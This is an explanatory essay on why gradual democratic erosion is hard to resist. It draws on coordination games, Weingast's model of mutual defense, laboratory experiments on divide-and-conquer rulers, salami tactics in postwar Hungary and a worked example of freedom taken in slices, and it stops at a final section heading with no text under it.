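# Why gradual democratic erosion is hard to resist: missing red lines and the coordination problem

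## What is gradual erosion, and what is a coordination problem?

Democratic backsliding, or democratic erosion, happens when an elected leader removes the constraints on their power, usually step by step. The leader normally keeps holding elections, but courts, legislatures, journalists and eventually voters lose the means to stop what the government does. Democracy can erode a long way without a day on which anyone could say it ended, and many people who would object to the end result do little about the individual steps. Political scientists explain part of that inaction as a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if enough others act too.

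Much of the current vocabulary comes from *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo. She defines backsliding broadly, as any state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. This covers actions by generals as well as presidents, and sudden changes as well as gradual ones. Others define it more narrowly. Stokes (2024), in *Trash-Talking Democracy*, counts only a substantial loss of accountability that a president or prime minister deliberately causes, and places erosion somewhere between normal government and a military coup.

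How common democratic erosion is depends on how it is measured. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, with 41 percent of the world's population. Some of the 44 were already autocracies. The scores come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that collects the judgments of several thousand country experts. Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, report that one older dataset showed backsliding in under 3 percent of its cases and another in over 11 percent. Datasets that agree closely on which countries are democracies agree much less on which of those countries are becoming less democratic.

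### The abrupt forms and the slow ones

Bermeo sorts backsliding into six forms. The word "incumbent" in the table means the leader or party now in office.

| Form | What happens | Trend, according to Bermeo |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coup | Soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the executive and set no date for giving power back | Declining |
| Executive coup, or self-coup | A leader already in office unlawfully seizes extra powers in one sweep, for instance by suspending the constitution | Declining |
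| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify the count | Declining |
| Promissory coup | Coup-makers present the ouster as a rescue of democracy and promise elections soon | A growing share of successful coups |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader weakens the checks on the office one by one, through formally legal changes | Rising |
| Strategic election manipulation | The incumbent tilts the contest long before polling day, for instance by packing the electoral commission or keeping rivals off the ballot | Rising |

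Executive aggrandizement is the form that matters most for resistance. For Bermeo, its defining feature is that every change is either put to some kind of vote or legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people. Turkey is her main illustration. In 2004 the government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities deemed controversial. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved some two dozen constitutional amendments, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Voters or their representatives had approved the changes, and Erdoğan's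 party had won its elections with growing shares of the vote.

The evidence that abrupt forms of backsliding have declined is fairly strong for the period Bermeo covers. She counts five self-coups in democracies during the 1990s (Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) and one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. A democracy's risk of a coup attempt reached a thirty-year low after 1995. Election observers broadly agree that blatant cheating on election day has become rarer, though they see no decline in electoral misconduct overall.

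Her data end by 2014, and events since then fit the trend less neatly. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025. Some overthrew governments that were hardly democratic (one family had ruled Gabon since 1967), so they are not direct evidence about a trend among democracies. Self-coups have not disappeared either. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 of them worldwide from 1950 to 2022, a broader count than Bermeo's because it includes any sitting national leader. In December 2024 the president of South Korea declared martial law.

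Bermeo argues that the mix of fast and slow forms changed because leaders respond to incentives. Donors began to cut off aid after illegal seizures of power, and there is good evidence that this reduced the number of coups. Election monitors made crude fraud riskier. If that is right, leaders now use the slow forms partly because governments and publics have learned to punish the fast ones, and the slow ones are hard to punish.

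Executive aggrandizement is usually slow, but slowness is not part of its definition. The United States lost 24 percent of its score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy in 2025 alone. Nord and colleagues classify this as executive aggrandizement and calculate that a comparable fall took over four years in Hungary and about a decade in India and Turkey. Since 2000 only six countries have had a larger one-year drop, five after military coups and one, Tunisia, after a self-coup. Erosion that takes a legal form can therefore be fast, and most of what follows about small steps applies less strongly where the steps are large and close together.

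### What holds an elected leader back

Political scientists divide the constraints on an executive into vertical and horizontal ones. Vertical constraints are those that citizens place on the government. In Stokes's account, voters can judge what incumbents have done and then keep them or vote them out. She therefore treats attacks on the press and civic organizations as attacks on voters too, because people cannot punish what they never hear about. Vertical constraints also include protests and strikes, which citizens can use between elections.

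Horizontal constraints operate inside the state. High courts, the legislature and official watchdogs monitor the executive and can block it when it breaks the law. Parties operate both inside and outside the state. An opposition party can use the legislature to obstruct and investigate the executive. The leader's own party may be a greater threat because, as Stokes observes, it can sometimes end a leader's career.

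Damage to one kind of constraint tends to spread to the other. In El Salvador in May 2021, a newly seated majority loyal to President Nayib Bukele dismissed Supreme Court judges and the attorney general. The reshaped court then relaxed the limit on presidential terms, so the loss of a horizontal check also changed voters' options at the next election. Censorship spreads damage in the opposite direction, because a legislature or court has a harder time confronting the executive when the public knows little about the dispute. Nord and colleagues find censorship worsening in 32 of their 44 countries, more than any other tactic.

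None of these constraints enforces itself. A court has no army, so its ruling binds a president only if officials carry it out, and they are more willing to do so if they expect wider resistance to a president who ignores the court. Legal limits therefore depend on what people expect of each other, which creates a coordination problem. This dependence is the core of a well-known model by the political scientist Barry Weingast.

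### Two citizens and a table

In the smallest possible case, a government announces a measure that harms two citizens, Ada and Ben. Each must decide whether to resist or stay home without knowing the other's choice. If both resist, the government withdraws the measure and each gets 2. If only one resists, the measure goes ahead and the resister also loses a job or goes to jail, for a payoff of −3. Anyone who stays home lives under the new measure and gets 0. Each cell lists Ada's payoff first and Ben's second.

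| | Ben resists | Ben stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada resists** | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **Ada stays home** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

A set of choices is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Resisting together is an equilibrium because if Ben is resisting, Ada's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if she went home, and the same holds for Ben. But staying home is also an equilibrium, because if Ben is at home, Ada's payoff would fall from 0 to −3 if she resisted. Both citizens know the payoffs and prefer resisting together, yet they can still get stuck at home.

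Which of the two equilibria occurs depends on how confident each citizen is that the other will resist. Let *p* be the probability that Ada assigns to Ben's resisting. Resisting gives her 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, and staying home gives her 0, so she resists only if *p* is above 0.6. (The game has a third equilibrium in which each resists with a probability of exactly 0.6, but it is unstable, because any slight shift in expectations tips both citizens toward resisting or staying home.) Ada therefore stays home at 55 percent confidence and resists at 65 percent, even though her opinion of the government is the same in both cases.

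A coordination problem differs from free riding, where people stay home because they hope others will do the work for them. Ada can't hope for that, because the effort would fail without her. A protest of a hundred thousand people would not fail because one person stayed home, so real protests usually involve both problems. The two-person game isolates the coordination problem, which would remain even if nobody were selfish or lazy.

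### Common knowledge and focal points

Suppose Ada learns that Ben hates the measure as much as she does. Ben still may not resist, because he will do so only if he expects Ada to, and he may not know how she feels. Even if he does know, he may doubt that she knows how he feels. They need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. A hundred thousand people can each privately detest a government without having any common knowledge of their shared opposition.

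For example, two friends might lose each other in a crowded street market when both their phones are dead. They don't care where they meet, so every stall is a possible equilibrium, but they have no way to agree on one. If there is a clock tower in the middle of the market, they will probably both end up under it. Each goes there because the other would expect to be looked for there. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called such a place a focal point, a conspicuous feature of a situation that people expect each other to choose even though they haven't agreed on it. The tower doesn't have to be close or convenient, but it does have to stand out, so it wouldn't help if the market had five identical towers.

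If a loudspeaker then announces that lost visitors should wait by the fountain, the friends will go there, because each heard the message and knows that the other must have heard it too. A note with the same words in each friend's pocket would work much less well, because neither could tell whether the other had one. Even accurate private information does not create common knowledge the way a public event can.

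When a president carries out a self-coup, everyone tends to learn on the same evening that the constitution has been suspended, and everyone knows that everyone else has learned it. Flagrant breaches of election rules can have a similar effect. Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, point to the mass protests that followed obviously stolen elections, and to the Gambia, where neighboring states sent troops soon after President Yahya Jammeh refused to accept defeat in the 2016 election. In these cases the breach served as a red line, a limit whose crossing people expect to set off joint resistance. A transition behind a legal front, they argue, gives opponents fewer such openings, because no single moment is clearly the violation. A change to the retirement age of judges, for example, is one legal change among many.

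### The puzzle, and the dispute over the threat

Gradual erosion is therefore puzzling because people who stand to lose from the end result, and who may well be a majority, do not stop the steps that lead there. Strategists have long used the term "salami tactics" for taking something in slices too thin to provoke a fight. Bermeo describes how such steps let a government deal with its opponents separately. New district boundaries or voter registration rules are too arcane to draw crowds. Restrictions on courts and media mainly anger judges and journalists, whom the government can dismiss as special interests. It can portray civic groups with foreign funding as tools of foreigners. The result, in her phrase, is "only fragmented resistance". Drawing on sixteen cases, Haggard and Kaufman's *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021) treats this gradualness as a cause of erosion in its own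 right, because it divides and disorients oppositions.

People may also stay off the streets because they approve of what the government is doing, so a lack of protest does not prove that a coordination problem exists. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed President Rafael Correa's call for a constitutional assembly, which then forced Congress into recess and took over its functions. Each of Correa's three elected predecessors had been driven from office early, and the established parties were discredited. Poverty and inequality then fell sharply under his government. A Correa voter at the time could reasonably have seen these events as repairing a broken system. Bermeo grants that backsliding can even be intended to deepen democracy, as when long-excluded groups demand institutions that include them. Bermeo also grants that the institutions under attack sometimes protect corrupt politicians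 or ruthless media owners.

A single step also doesn't show which way a country is heading. Stokes lists leaders who bent or broke rules without eroding their democracies, including Franklin Roosevelt, who threatened to pack the US Supreme Court, and Helmut Kohl, who violated Germany's campaign finance laws. To avoid false alarms, Waldner and Lust require deterioration in at least two of three areas: electoral competition, participation and accountability. This rule is sensible for scholars classifying past cases but less useful to a citizen looking at the first court reform, when a second area has not yet deteriorated and may never do so.

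This disagreement over whether democracy is at stake makes coordination harder even for people who are certain of the danger. Ada and Ben both knew that the measure harmed them. Suppose instead that Ada thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Ben supports the government and sees the measure as overdue reform. She can then be at most 50 percent confident that he will resist. She needs to be 60 percent confident, so she stays home even if she is sure that every opponent of the measure would turn out.

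## Why do limits on rulers depend on citizens acting together?

The measure in the example of Ada and Ben harmed both of them, so each at least wanted the other to resist. A ruler can often avoid uniting people in this way by harming some and rewarding others. Weingast (1997) models both situations in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. He treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose positions differ, and argues that democracy lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that officials respect the limits on their power because it is in their own interest. It is in their interest if they expect citizens to act together against anyone who oversteps those limits.

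### A ruler and two groups

The game has three players, a ruler and two groups of citizens called A and B. The ruler moves first and can leave both groups alone, rob one of them or rob both. Weingast calls any violation of a group's rights a transgression. The groups then decide, without knowing each other's choice, whether to resist or acquiesce. A group that resists loses something whether or not it succeeds, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

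*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) turns this game into a laboratory experiment. The ruler starts with 6 units and each group with 8. A successful robbery takes 6 from the victim, but half of that is wasted, so the ruler gets only 3. A ruler who robs just one group passes 1 of those 3 units to the other group, the beneficiary. Resisting reduces a group's payoff by 1. Each cell lists the payoffs of the ruler, A and B, in that order.

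| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob A, pay B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob B, pay A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler robs A and pays B, and the game lasts a single round. B gets 9 by acquiescing, whatever A does. Resisting would give B 8 if A acquiesces and 7 if A resists, so B acquiesces. A can predict this, and resisting alone would leave A with 1 instead of 2, so A acquiesces too. The ruler ends up with 8 instead of 6, but the three players' combined payoff falls from 22 to 19.

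B would acquiesce even if A were certain to resist, so more confidence would not help. This differs from Ada's case, since she stayed home because she was less than 60 percent sure that Ben would go. A also could not rely on a promise of help from B, because B would gain by breaking it. By giving B a third of the loot, the ruler has set the two groups' interests against each other, and no outcome remains that both would prefer to the current one.

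Robbing both groups at once is riskier for the ruler. Resisting together and acquiescing together are both equilibria, as they were for Ada and Ben. Each group gets 7 if both resist and 2 if neither does. With these payoffs, a group does better by resisting if it thinks the chance that the other will resist is above one in six. The ruler would get 12 instead of 6 if the groups failed to coordinate, but nothing if they resisted together.

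The single-round game has three equilibria in which players don't choose at random. In these, the ruler robs A, B, or both, and nobody resists. Leaving both groups alone is not an equilibrium, because the ruler could always do better by robbing one group and paying the other.

### How repetition makes restraint possible

Groups usually live under the same institutions for years, so B might defend A today to get A's help later. In Weingast's solution, each group resists every transgression against either group, as long as the other has always done the same. A group that ever fails to resist permanently loses the other's help. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy because a single lapse sets off a lasting punishment. The ruler leaves both groups alone while they keep defending each other, but robs both in every round after a lapse.

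Whether this works depends on whether B would rather take the payment. If the ruler robs A and B acquiesces, B gets 9 in that round instead of 7, a gain of 2. From the next round on, the ruler robs both groups and B gets 2 instead of 8, a loss of 6 every round. How heavily those losses weigh depends on B's discount factor *δ*, the value B places on a payoff one round away as a fraction of the same payoff now. The future losses add up to

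6(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) = 6*δ* / (1 − *δ*).

B is better off resisting if this sum is greater than 2, which is true whenever *δ* is above 1/4. The ruler can then expect joint resistance to any transgression and does not attempt one. An outside observer would see a law-abiding ruler and quiet citizens, with little sign that the threat of resistance keeps the ruler law-abiding.

A threshold of 1/4 requires little patience. Someone who values next year's income at only 30 percent of this year's would still turn down the payment. Even if the ruler gave B all 3 units and kept nothing, the threshold would rise only to 0.4. The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be another round, so it drops if B expects to emigrate or expects the regime to collapse. With payoffs like these, though, doubt about what the other group will do is a more likely reason for failure than impatience.

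### Why repetition is not enough

The same repeated game has other equilibria, and some are bad for one or both groups. In one of them, the ruler robs A in every round regardless of what has happened before, and both groups acquiesce unless the ruler robs both at once. No player can gain by changing strategy alone. B gets 9 each round, A would only lose another 1 by resisting, and the ruler would get 6 by stopping or 0 by robbing both. This remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, because B doesn't expect to need A's help and so has no reason to fear losing it.

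Rulers can also remember who resisted, which Weingast's analysis left out. Cason and Mui consider a ruler who begins by robbing A and paying B, but who switches to robbing B and paying A if B resists. If A accepts the payment, B has spent money defending A and is robbed in every later round as a result. The ruler stops only if A also refuses the payment.

Cason and Mui show that, against such a ruler, there is an equilibrium in which a beneficiary who cares only about money never resists. A beneficiary who dislikes what the ruler is doing may resist, but only if they are patient enough and fairly confident that the other group feels the same way. Some robbery happens even when resistance eventually succeeds, because the groups can learn about each other only by risking losses. Repeated interaction therefore helps the ruler as well as the citizens.

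The threat that sustains mutual defense may also be weaker than it looks. If one group fails to defend the other, both are supposed to put up with robbery forever, although they would be better off forgiving each other and resisting. If B expects A to forgive it, B has less to lose by taking the payment.

### How a constitution or pact selects an equilibrium

Because several equilibria are possible, the groups need some way to arrive at the same expectations. Weingast argues that a constitution or a pact between rival elites can serve as a focal point, like the clock tower in the market. By specifying which acts count as transgressions, it lets each group predict when the other will resist, and lets the ruler predict this too.

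Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, partly by revoking the charters of towns they controlled, and the rival Tories largely supported him. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well, removing many of them from office. These attacks united the two parties. Leading figures from both invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a monarch could not do, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. The two parties would no longer tolerate these acts against either of them.

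Like any legal limit, a constitution works only through what people expect of each other, so two countries with identical constitutions could have very different governments. Most national constitutions last less than two decades, according to *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015).

Coordination is only part of what keeps a constitution in place. In *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, Mittal and Weingast argue that a constitution must also lower the stakes of politics, because groups that fear losing what they value most may back a coup, as in Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973. Citizens' ability to act together can therefore threaten the rules as well as defend them, since a group able to bring down a lawless ruler may also be able to bring down a lawful one. Mittal and Weingast add that the rules must adapt to economic and social change,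 because a bargain that suited every important group when they made it may stop suiting some of them.

### From constitutions to law in general

The same reasoning may explain how law works even where no state enforces it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, replace the ruler with a seller and the two groups with two buyers. In each round the seller can do something profitable that a buyer may regard as a breach of contract. A buyer can respond only by refusing to deal with the seller in the next round. Only a boycott by both buyers costs the seller enough to prevent breaches.

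The two buyers judge breaches by different private standards, which Hadfield and Weingast call idiosyncratic logics, and neither can observe the other's. So both can see exactly what the seller did and still not know whether the other will join a boycott over it. They need a common logic, a shared public scheme for classifying conduct as punishable or acceptable. The institution that provides it could be a court, a respected individual, or a merchants' guild.

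A buyer will follow the common logic only if it protects that buyer often enough to justify boycotting on other people's behalf. The logic can differ somewhat from the buyer's own standard, but if it ignores one buyer's interests, that buyer stops taking part, the boycotts fail and the seller can cheat both buyers. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that a working legal order must benefit everyone whose participation is essential to enforcement.

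When groups defend each other only because they need each other's help, groups whose help is not essential get no protection. If a country has two groups and the ruler needs only one of them to acquiesce, each group needs the other to resist. In a country with twenty groups, fifteen might be able to restrain the government alone, and they would have no strategic reason to defend the other five. A system of mutual defense can therefore be stable and still leave some minorities exposed, unless the larger groups protect them out of principle or for fear of being next.

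Hadfield and Weingast also derive familiar legal virtues from the need to coordinate. Rules have to be public, clear and stable so that each buyer can predict how the institution will classify an act and expect the other buyer to predict the same. They should come from one authoritative source, because if two institutions issued contradictory rulings, people would not know which one others would follow. Open and impartial reasoning helps people work out how a rule applies to unforeseen cases. Philosophers of law such as Lon Fuller had compiled similar lists, but largely to describe what law ought to be.

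Hadfield and Weingast cite ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and gold-rush California before it had a state government as places with a good deal of legal order but no central enforcement agency. They also suggest that the rule of law is unlikely to work if its only enforcer is a state agency with a monopoly on force. They do not claim to know how to build legal order where it is missing. An account of what sustains an equilibrium does not explain how to reach it from a different one.

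### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested the repeated game in 42 sessions with 378 students from Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. The students played in groups of one ruler and two citizens, and each kept the same role for the whole session. The instructions avoided political language. The ruler, called "Person 1", chose one of four "earnings squares", and the citizens, Persons 2 and 3, then each chose X or Y. After every round, all three saw one another's choices and earnings.

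Some groups stayed together for 50 rounds and others for 8. A third set played until an eight-sided die came up 8, for an expected length of 8 rounds. For comparison, Cason and Mui used 144 subjects from an earlier experiment who got new partners at random every round, which comes close to the single-round game. In about half the sessions, the two citizens could also exchange a message before choosing, but only to say whether they intended to play X or Y. The ruler knew about the messages but could not read them.

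The table gives the share of rounds in which rulers transgressed, leaving out the first 20 rounds of each session, when subjects were still learning.

| How long partners stayed together | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Until the die came up 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% |

Repetition alone did not protect citizens well. Without messages, rulers on average still transgressed in at least two-thirds of rounds. The improvement over the single-round game was statistically clear only for groups that stayed together for 50 rounds. Results also varied greatly between sessions with the same rules. In the 8-round version, one session had a transgression rate of 34.5 percent and two had rates of 97.6 percent. One would expect this variation in a game with many equilibria, where early events can lead identical groups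 to different outcomes.

Rulers quickly learned that they gained by dividing the citizens. In the first ten rounds, some tried robbing both citizens, who jointly resisted 69 percent of those attempts. After that, 95.5 percent of transgressions hit one citizen and rewarded the other. Joint resistance to this kind of transgression was much rarer, averaging between 7 and 14 percent in the later rounds of the versions without messages. The figures come from different stages of play and are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large and in the direction expected from the payoffs.

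Rulers also retaliated against beneficiaries who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at the 8-round games in which the ruler transgressed in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, the ruler began by dividing the citizens and only the beneficiary resisted. The ruler then made the beneficiary the victim in eight of the nine. When both citizens resisted, the ruler made the beneficiary the victim in 10 of 13 games. These samples are small and include only games in which robbery persisted, so they are weak evidence of how often resistance succeeds. When Cason and Mui pooled all the repeated versions, they again found that rulers were more likely to switch victims after a beneficiary resisted.

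Beneficiaries who turned down the payment risked retaliation, but the risk was sometimes worthwhile. Their resistance was the behavior most closely associated with an end to the robbery. In 30 of the eight-round games, the ruler tried to divide the citizens at least once but had stopped by the end and left both alone for at least half the rounds. The beneficiary had resisted in 26 of those 30 games.

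### Secrecy and conversation

Cason and Mui tested whether fear of retaliation kept beneficiaries from resisting. In one version of the 8-round game, they shuffled the citizens' labels every round so the ruler could not tell which ones had resisted earlier. Resistance by beneficiaries rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

Fear of retaliation is a plausible explanation for the difference, but not the only one. The shuffling also kept the ruler from repeatedly rewarding the same citizen. Someone who benefited in one round could well be the victim in the next, and so had more reason to want robbery to stop altogether. Both explanations imply that a ruler gains by knowing exactly whom to punish and reward.

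Nonbinding messages reduced transgressions in every version, and the beneficiary's message mattered much more than the victim's. The two citizens resisted together between 1 and 4 percent of the time when only the victim signaled an intention to resist, and between 48 and 70 percent of the time when both signaled it. A beneficiary's offer of help is more informative than a victim's call for it, because most beneficiaries don't make an offer, while everyone already assumes that victims want help.

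Free conversation was even more effective. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) found a joint resistance rate of 58 percent when citizens could write whatever they liked, compared with 15 percent when the format was more restrictive. Choosing their own words helped citizens more than having several chances to state their intentions.

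This gives rulers a motive to watch or suppress communication, even when it isn't political. In the earlier paper, Cason and Mui argue that any continuing social contact can help people learn who would make sacrifices for others. They cite China's requirement that microblog users register under their real names. In the experiment, the ruler couldn't read citizens' messages, a protection that people under surveillance don't have.

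### What students and small stakes can show

The experiments are good evidence of how changing one feature of the game affects behavior. Subjects faced the same payoffs with and without messages, so a change in their behavior is hard to attribute to differences in culture or ideology. The experiments also show that intelligent people with a clear description of the game often fail to find the equilibrium that is best for the citizens. This was not obvious beforehand, since repeated play made that equilibrium possible.

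The percentages should not be applied to real countries. Subjects typically earned 25 to 40 US dollars at Purdue, or 30 to 60 Australian dollars at Monash, over roughly 50 rounds, so a typical round was worth less than one US dollar. People who resist a real government can lose their jobs or their freedom, which would probably make resistance rarer than in the laboratory. But the neutral instructions removed most of what makes people angry at governments, and anger might make resistance more common. It is not clear which effect is larger.

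The rulers in the experiments were also weaker than real ones, since they could not jail anyone, censor messages or change the rules of the game. Each "group" of citizens was a single student, whereas a real group must first get its own members to act. Cason and Mui (2015) partly addressed this second limitation in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, where a group of people made each player's decisions. Resistance and divide-and-conquer were as common as with individual players. That makes the findings somewhat more general, but a laboratory group can reach a decision far more easily than a party can get a million supporters into the streets.

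### When citizens disagree about what a transgression is

The model and the experiments both assume that players can always see what the ruler did and agree on whether it was a transgression. This is often false in politics. All three players in the game know when a subject has lost 6 units, but citizens whose government has reorganized the courts may not know whether anyone has lost anything.

Trigger strategies are especially vulnerable to disagreement. Suppose the government takes a step that A regards as an attack on its rights, but B does nothing because it sincerely regards the step as ordinary policy. A cannot distinguish this from betrayal, and under the rules of mutual defense it should never help B again. A single honest disagreement can therefore end the cooperation that was supposed to protect both groups. The groups could adopt more forgiving strategies, but then a group that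 took the ruler's payment could also claim that it had honestly disagreed.

Mittal and Weingast write that citizens typically disagree about fundamental rights and the proper procedures of government, which makes spontaneous coordination "nearly impossible". In their view, this is why constitutions matter. A focal point lets people with different opinions act on one standard. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the buyers likewise boycott according to a common logic that neither fully shares.

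This is a good answer to the charge that the theory ignores disagreement, but it doesn't explain how people who disagree about rights come to agree on a standard. Mittal and Weingast admit that "we know too little about how such focal points are created", but observe that elites often create them through pacts during crises. If so, a country whose democracy erodes gradually, without a crisis, may not get a new focal point when it needs one.

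A constitution helps citizens act together only if they read it the same way. A fixed date for the next election leaves little room for argument, but a guarantee of judicial independence can support opposite conclusions about the same reform. Mittal and Weingast suggest that a supreme court can settle such disputes because its published opinions create new focal points. But they add that this requires decisions with widespread public support, so a court is least able to coordinate people on the questions that divide them most.

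A ruler's allies can also take over the court that decides whether he has overstepped his powers, as Bukele's did when they replaced El Salvador's Supreme Court judges. Citizens who relied on the court's rulings would then have had no reason to resist the relaxation of term limits, and those who rejected the rulings would have needed another standard that enough people shared.

Weingast's theory is therefore most convincing for acts that nearly everyone can see and would classify the same way, such as a ruler's refusal to leave office after losing an election. It is less convincing for an act that is lawful in form and helps some groups, or for a step too small for most people to consider a transgression.

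## How do small steps avoid setting off resistance?

Salami tactics, the taking of something in thin slices, got their name from the Communist takeover of Hungary after the Second World War.

### From Hungary to the Cold War

In the Hungarian election of November 1945, the Communists won 17 percent of the vote and the Smallholders' Party won 56 percent. Less than three years later the Communists controlled the country. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi (1952), explained in *How we took over Hungary* that his party opened with modest demands so that its opponents would not join forces. It asked for government control of the banks before asking to nationalize the largest ones, and it took over industry in four or five phases. It also kept quiet about its final aim, a dictatorship of the proletariat, because talk of it would have alarmed its coalition partners.

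The Communists dismantled the Smallholders in the same way. In March 1946, after more than 40,000 workers demonstrated, the Smallholders gave in to a demand to expel 21 of their deputies. More expulsions and then arrests followed, and in 1947 the Smallholder prime minister resigned while abroad. Rákosi called this slicing away of a rival party "salami tactics."

Small steps were only part of the Communists' method in Hungary. They insisted on complete control of the security police from the day it was set up, and Rákosi credits the Soviet Union, whose troops were in the country, with making the takeover possible. Hungary is therefore poor evidence that small steps are enough by themselves. Rákosi's account is more useful for showing why someone would choose them, although he was speaking in hindsight and had reason to make events look planned.

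Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He starts with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, wades, and goes a little deeper. Before long the parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling explains that any commitment has a threshold, usually unclear, below which nobody will enforce it. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An adversary can therefore make a small intrusion, call it an accident if it meets resistance, and otherwise treat it as a precedent.

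Schelling adds that salami tactics sometimes fail, as they did for the Soviet Union in Cuba. He suggests that a country unable to enforce every detail of a commitment may benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting. Citizens would find this hard to copy because, unlike a government, they would first have to coordinate on overreacting.

### Why no step stands out

The child's parents face a version of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if that reasoning is repeated often enough, a single grain would have to be a heap. APA Blog's *Sorites Authoritarianism* (2019) gives a common answer, that "heap" is a vague word. Being a heap comes in degrees, with clear cases at either end and debatable ones in between.

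"Democracy" is vague in the same way. If no single step turns a democracy into something else, a government can defend each measure by truthfully saying that the country will still be a democracy afterward. This is a bad argument for the whole series, because steps that each leave the country a democracy can together turn it into something else. But the argument can be politically effective, because opponents need a particular step to fight over. The two friends in the market could find each other because there was only one clock tower. Faced with twenty similar measures, citizens who all reject the end result may each resist a different one, or wait for a clearer one.

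Scholars have trouble finding the line too. In *Backsliding* (2021), Haggard and Kaufman say that a country has reverted to authoritarian rule once its score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index falls below 0.5, but they admit that the cutoff is arbitrary. They classify Hungary as a democracy, but note that it fell below the line in a revised version of the data. Citizens could not organize a protest around a threshold like this.

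The comparison with sand is limited because political measures, unlike grains, differ from one another. Canceling an election is an obvious thing to fight over, however gradual the earlier changes were. So a leader benefits from vagueness only while small steps are enough to get what he wants.

### A freedom cut into twenty slices

Citizens may decide not to resist even if they can measure every loss exactly. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) models how states expand at a rival's expense without provoking a war. In the model, the rival gives way whenever retaliating would harm it more than the present and future losses it expects to prevent. The same rule can apply to citizens deciding whether to resist a leader.

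Suppose the citizens have a freedom worth 100 to them, which the leader takes in twenty slices of 5. Resisting costs 8. If resistance succeeds, it saves the current slice and any later ones the leader would have taken, but it does not bring back earlier ones. At the start, citizens think resistance would succeed with probability 0.2. They put the chance that the slicing will continue to the end at 0.3, and otherwise expect it to stop after the first slice. Resisting is then worth

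0.2 × (5 + 0.3 × 95) = 6.7.

This is less than the cost of resisting, which is 8, so they hold back. By the thirteenth slice they are certain that the leader will take everything, but only 40 is left. The leader has also had time to weaken the courts and the press, so the chance of success has fallen to 0.1. Resisting is now worth 0.1 × 40 = 4, and they hold back again. If they had known the leader's plan at the start, resisting would have been worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is 2.5 times the cost.

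The table adds a point in between, with plausible values for the two probabilities.

| Moment | Freedom left | Chance that slicing continues | Chance of success | Value of resisting (cost: 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slice | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| Seventh slice | 70 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| Thirteenth slice | 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| First slice, with full knowledge | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 20 |

No slice is worth fighting over for its own sake, because resisting means giving up 8 to save 5, even if resistance is sure to work. Whether citizens resist therefore depends on what they believe about later slices. At the start, they would resist if they put the chance that the leader will continue at 0.37 instead of 0.3, so uncertainty about the leader's intentions helps the leader a great deal. Maass makes the same point about expansionist states, which have a strong incentive to present their ambitions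 as limited.

If a leader tried to take all 100 at once, citizens would already know what was at stake and would resist. The citizens' chance of success would probably also be higher than 0.2, because everyone would be reacting to the same event.

Slicing does not always work, even with these payoffs. If citizens became certain of the leader's plan by the fifth slice, with 80 left and a 0.17 chance of success, resisting would be worth 13.6. The outcome depends on whether they learn the plan faster than they lose the means to stop it. The example also treats citizens as a single decision-maker, so it doesn't show how the coordination problem affects their chance of success. If each person expects the others to wait for a later slice, that chance may be far below 0.2 from the start.

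### Why a court that foresees the outcome may still give way

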